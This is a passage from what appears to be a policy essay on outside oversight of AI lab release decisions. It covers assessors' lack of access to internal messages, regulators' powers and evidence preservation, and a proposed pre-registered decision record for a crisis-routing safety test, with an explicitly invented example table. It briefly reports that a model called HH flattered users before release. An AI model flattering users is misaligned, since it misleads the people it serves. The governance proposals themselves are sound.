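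For questions about release decisions, the most serious gap in assessors' access may be internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees discussed HH's flattery in a Slack channel before its release, and they also received Turley's "Code Orange" through Slack. Assessors under the current terms could have missed both. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

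Government agencies can request information that the assessors can't see. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded records from chatbot companies, and state attorneys general have asked companies to separate revenue goals from safety decisions. A company could appear to comply with the attorneys general's request by moving its safety team to another part of the organization chart. To find out whether the separation is real, an investigator would need the release rule for each test, the name of the person who applied it, and any usage target that person had.

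US companies generally have no duty to publish A/B tests, but a company that is sued, or reasonably expects to be, must preserve relevant evidence. For OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, that probably includes experiments on how the chatbot treats people in distress. But the company doesn't have to record why it made a decision, and managers who fear lawsuits may write less down. Regulators could require a numbered register of every test that changes a safety restriction, so that a missing record would leave a gap in the numbering.

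### A decision record for the router

The lab should fill in the first part of the record before the test begins and the rest before it announces a decision. The table continues the invented example.

| Item | Written before the test | Added afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Head of safety decides; head of product may object in writing | Release to adults; product objected |
| Size and length | 120,000 flagged adults per group, two weeks; daily checks for harm only | Ran as planned |
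| Success metric | Flagged users who get a bad reply; must fall by at least a fifth | Down from 5.0% to 2.5% |
| Blocking guardrail | Stop if any routed reply explains a suicide method | None in 10,000 users' conversations; the rate could still be 3 in 10,000 |
| Review guardrail | Read conversations unless the test rules out a fall of 0.5 points in return visits | Down 1.2 points; graders read 400 conversations |
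| Price | At most 10 false alarms per person spared | 12; limit breached |
| Subgroups | Heavy users and people flagged before, using the previous month's data; minors get the router without a test | Heavy users' return visits down 3 points |
| Holdout | Random-order rollout over six weeks; nobody waits longer | Survey both early and late groups after three months |
| Override | Chief executive only, in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee | Price limit waived for 30 days |
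| Reasons | The default model handles crises badly, but the cautious one may drive people away | Users can undo a false alarm; engineers must narrow the classifier within the 30 days |

The record should also include the product team's objection in its own words and what the graders found in the 400 conversations. If the classifier still causes too many false alarms when the 30 days end, the chief executive has to sign a new override or withdraw the router.

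On the day the test begins, the lab can give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) of the first part of the record. An assessor who later receives the record can recalculate the code and check that it matches, which would show that nobody changed the plan after seeing the results. The fingerprint reveals nothing about users or unreleased products, so a company could provide one for every safety test it runs.
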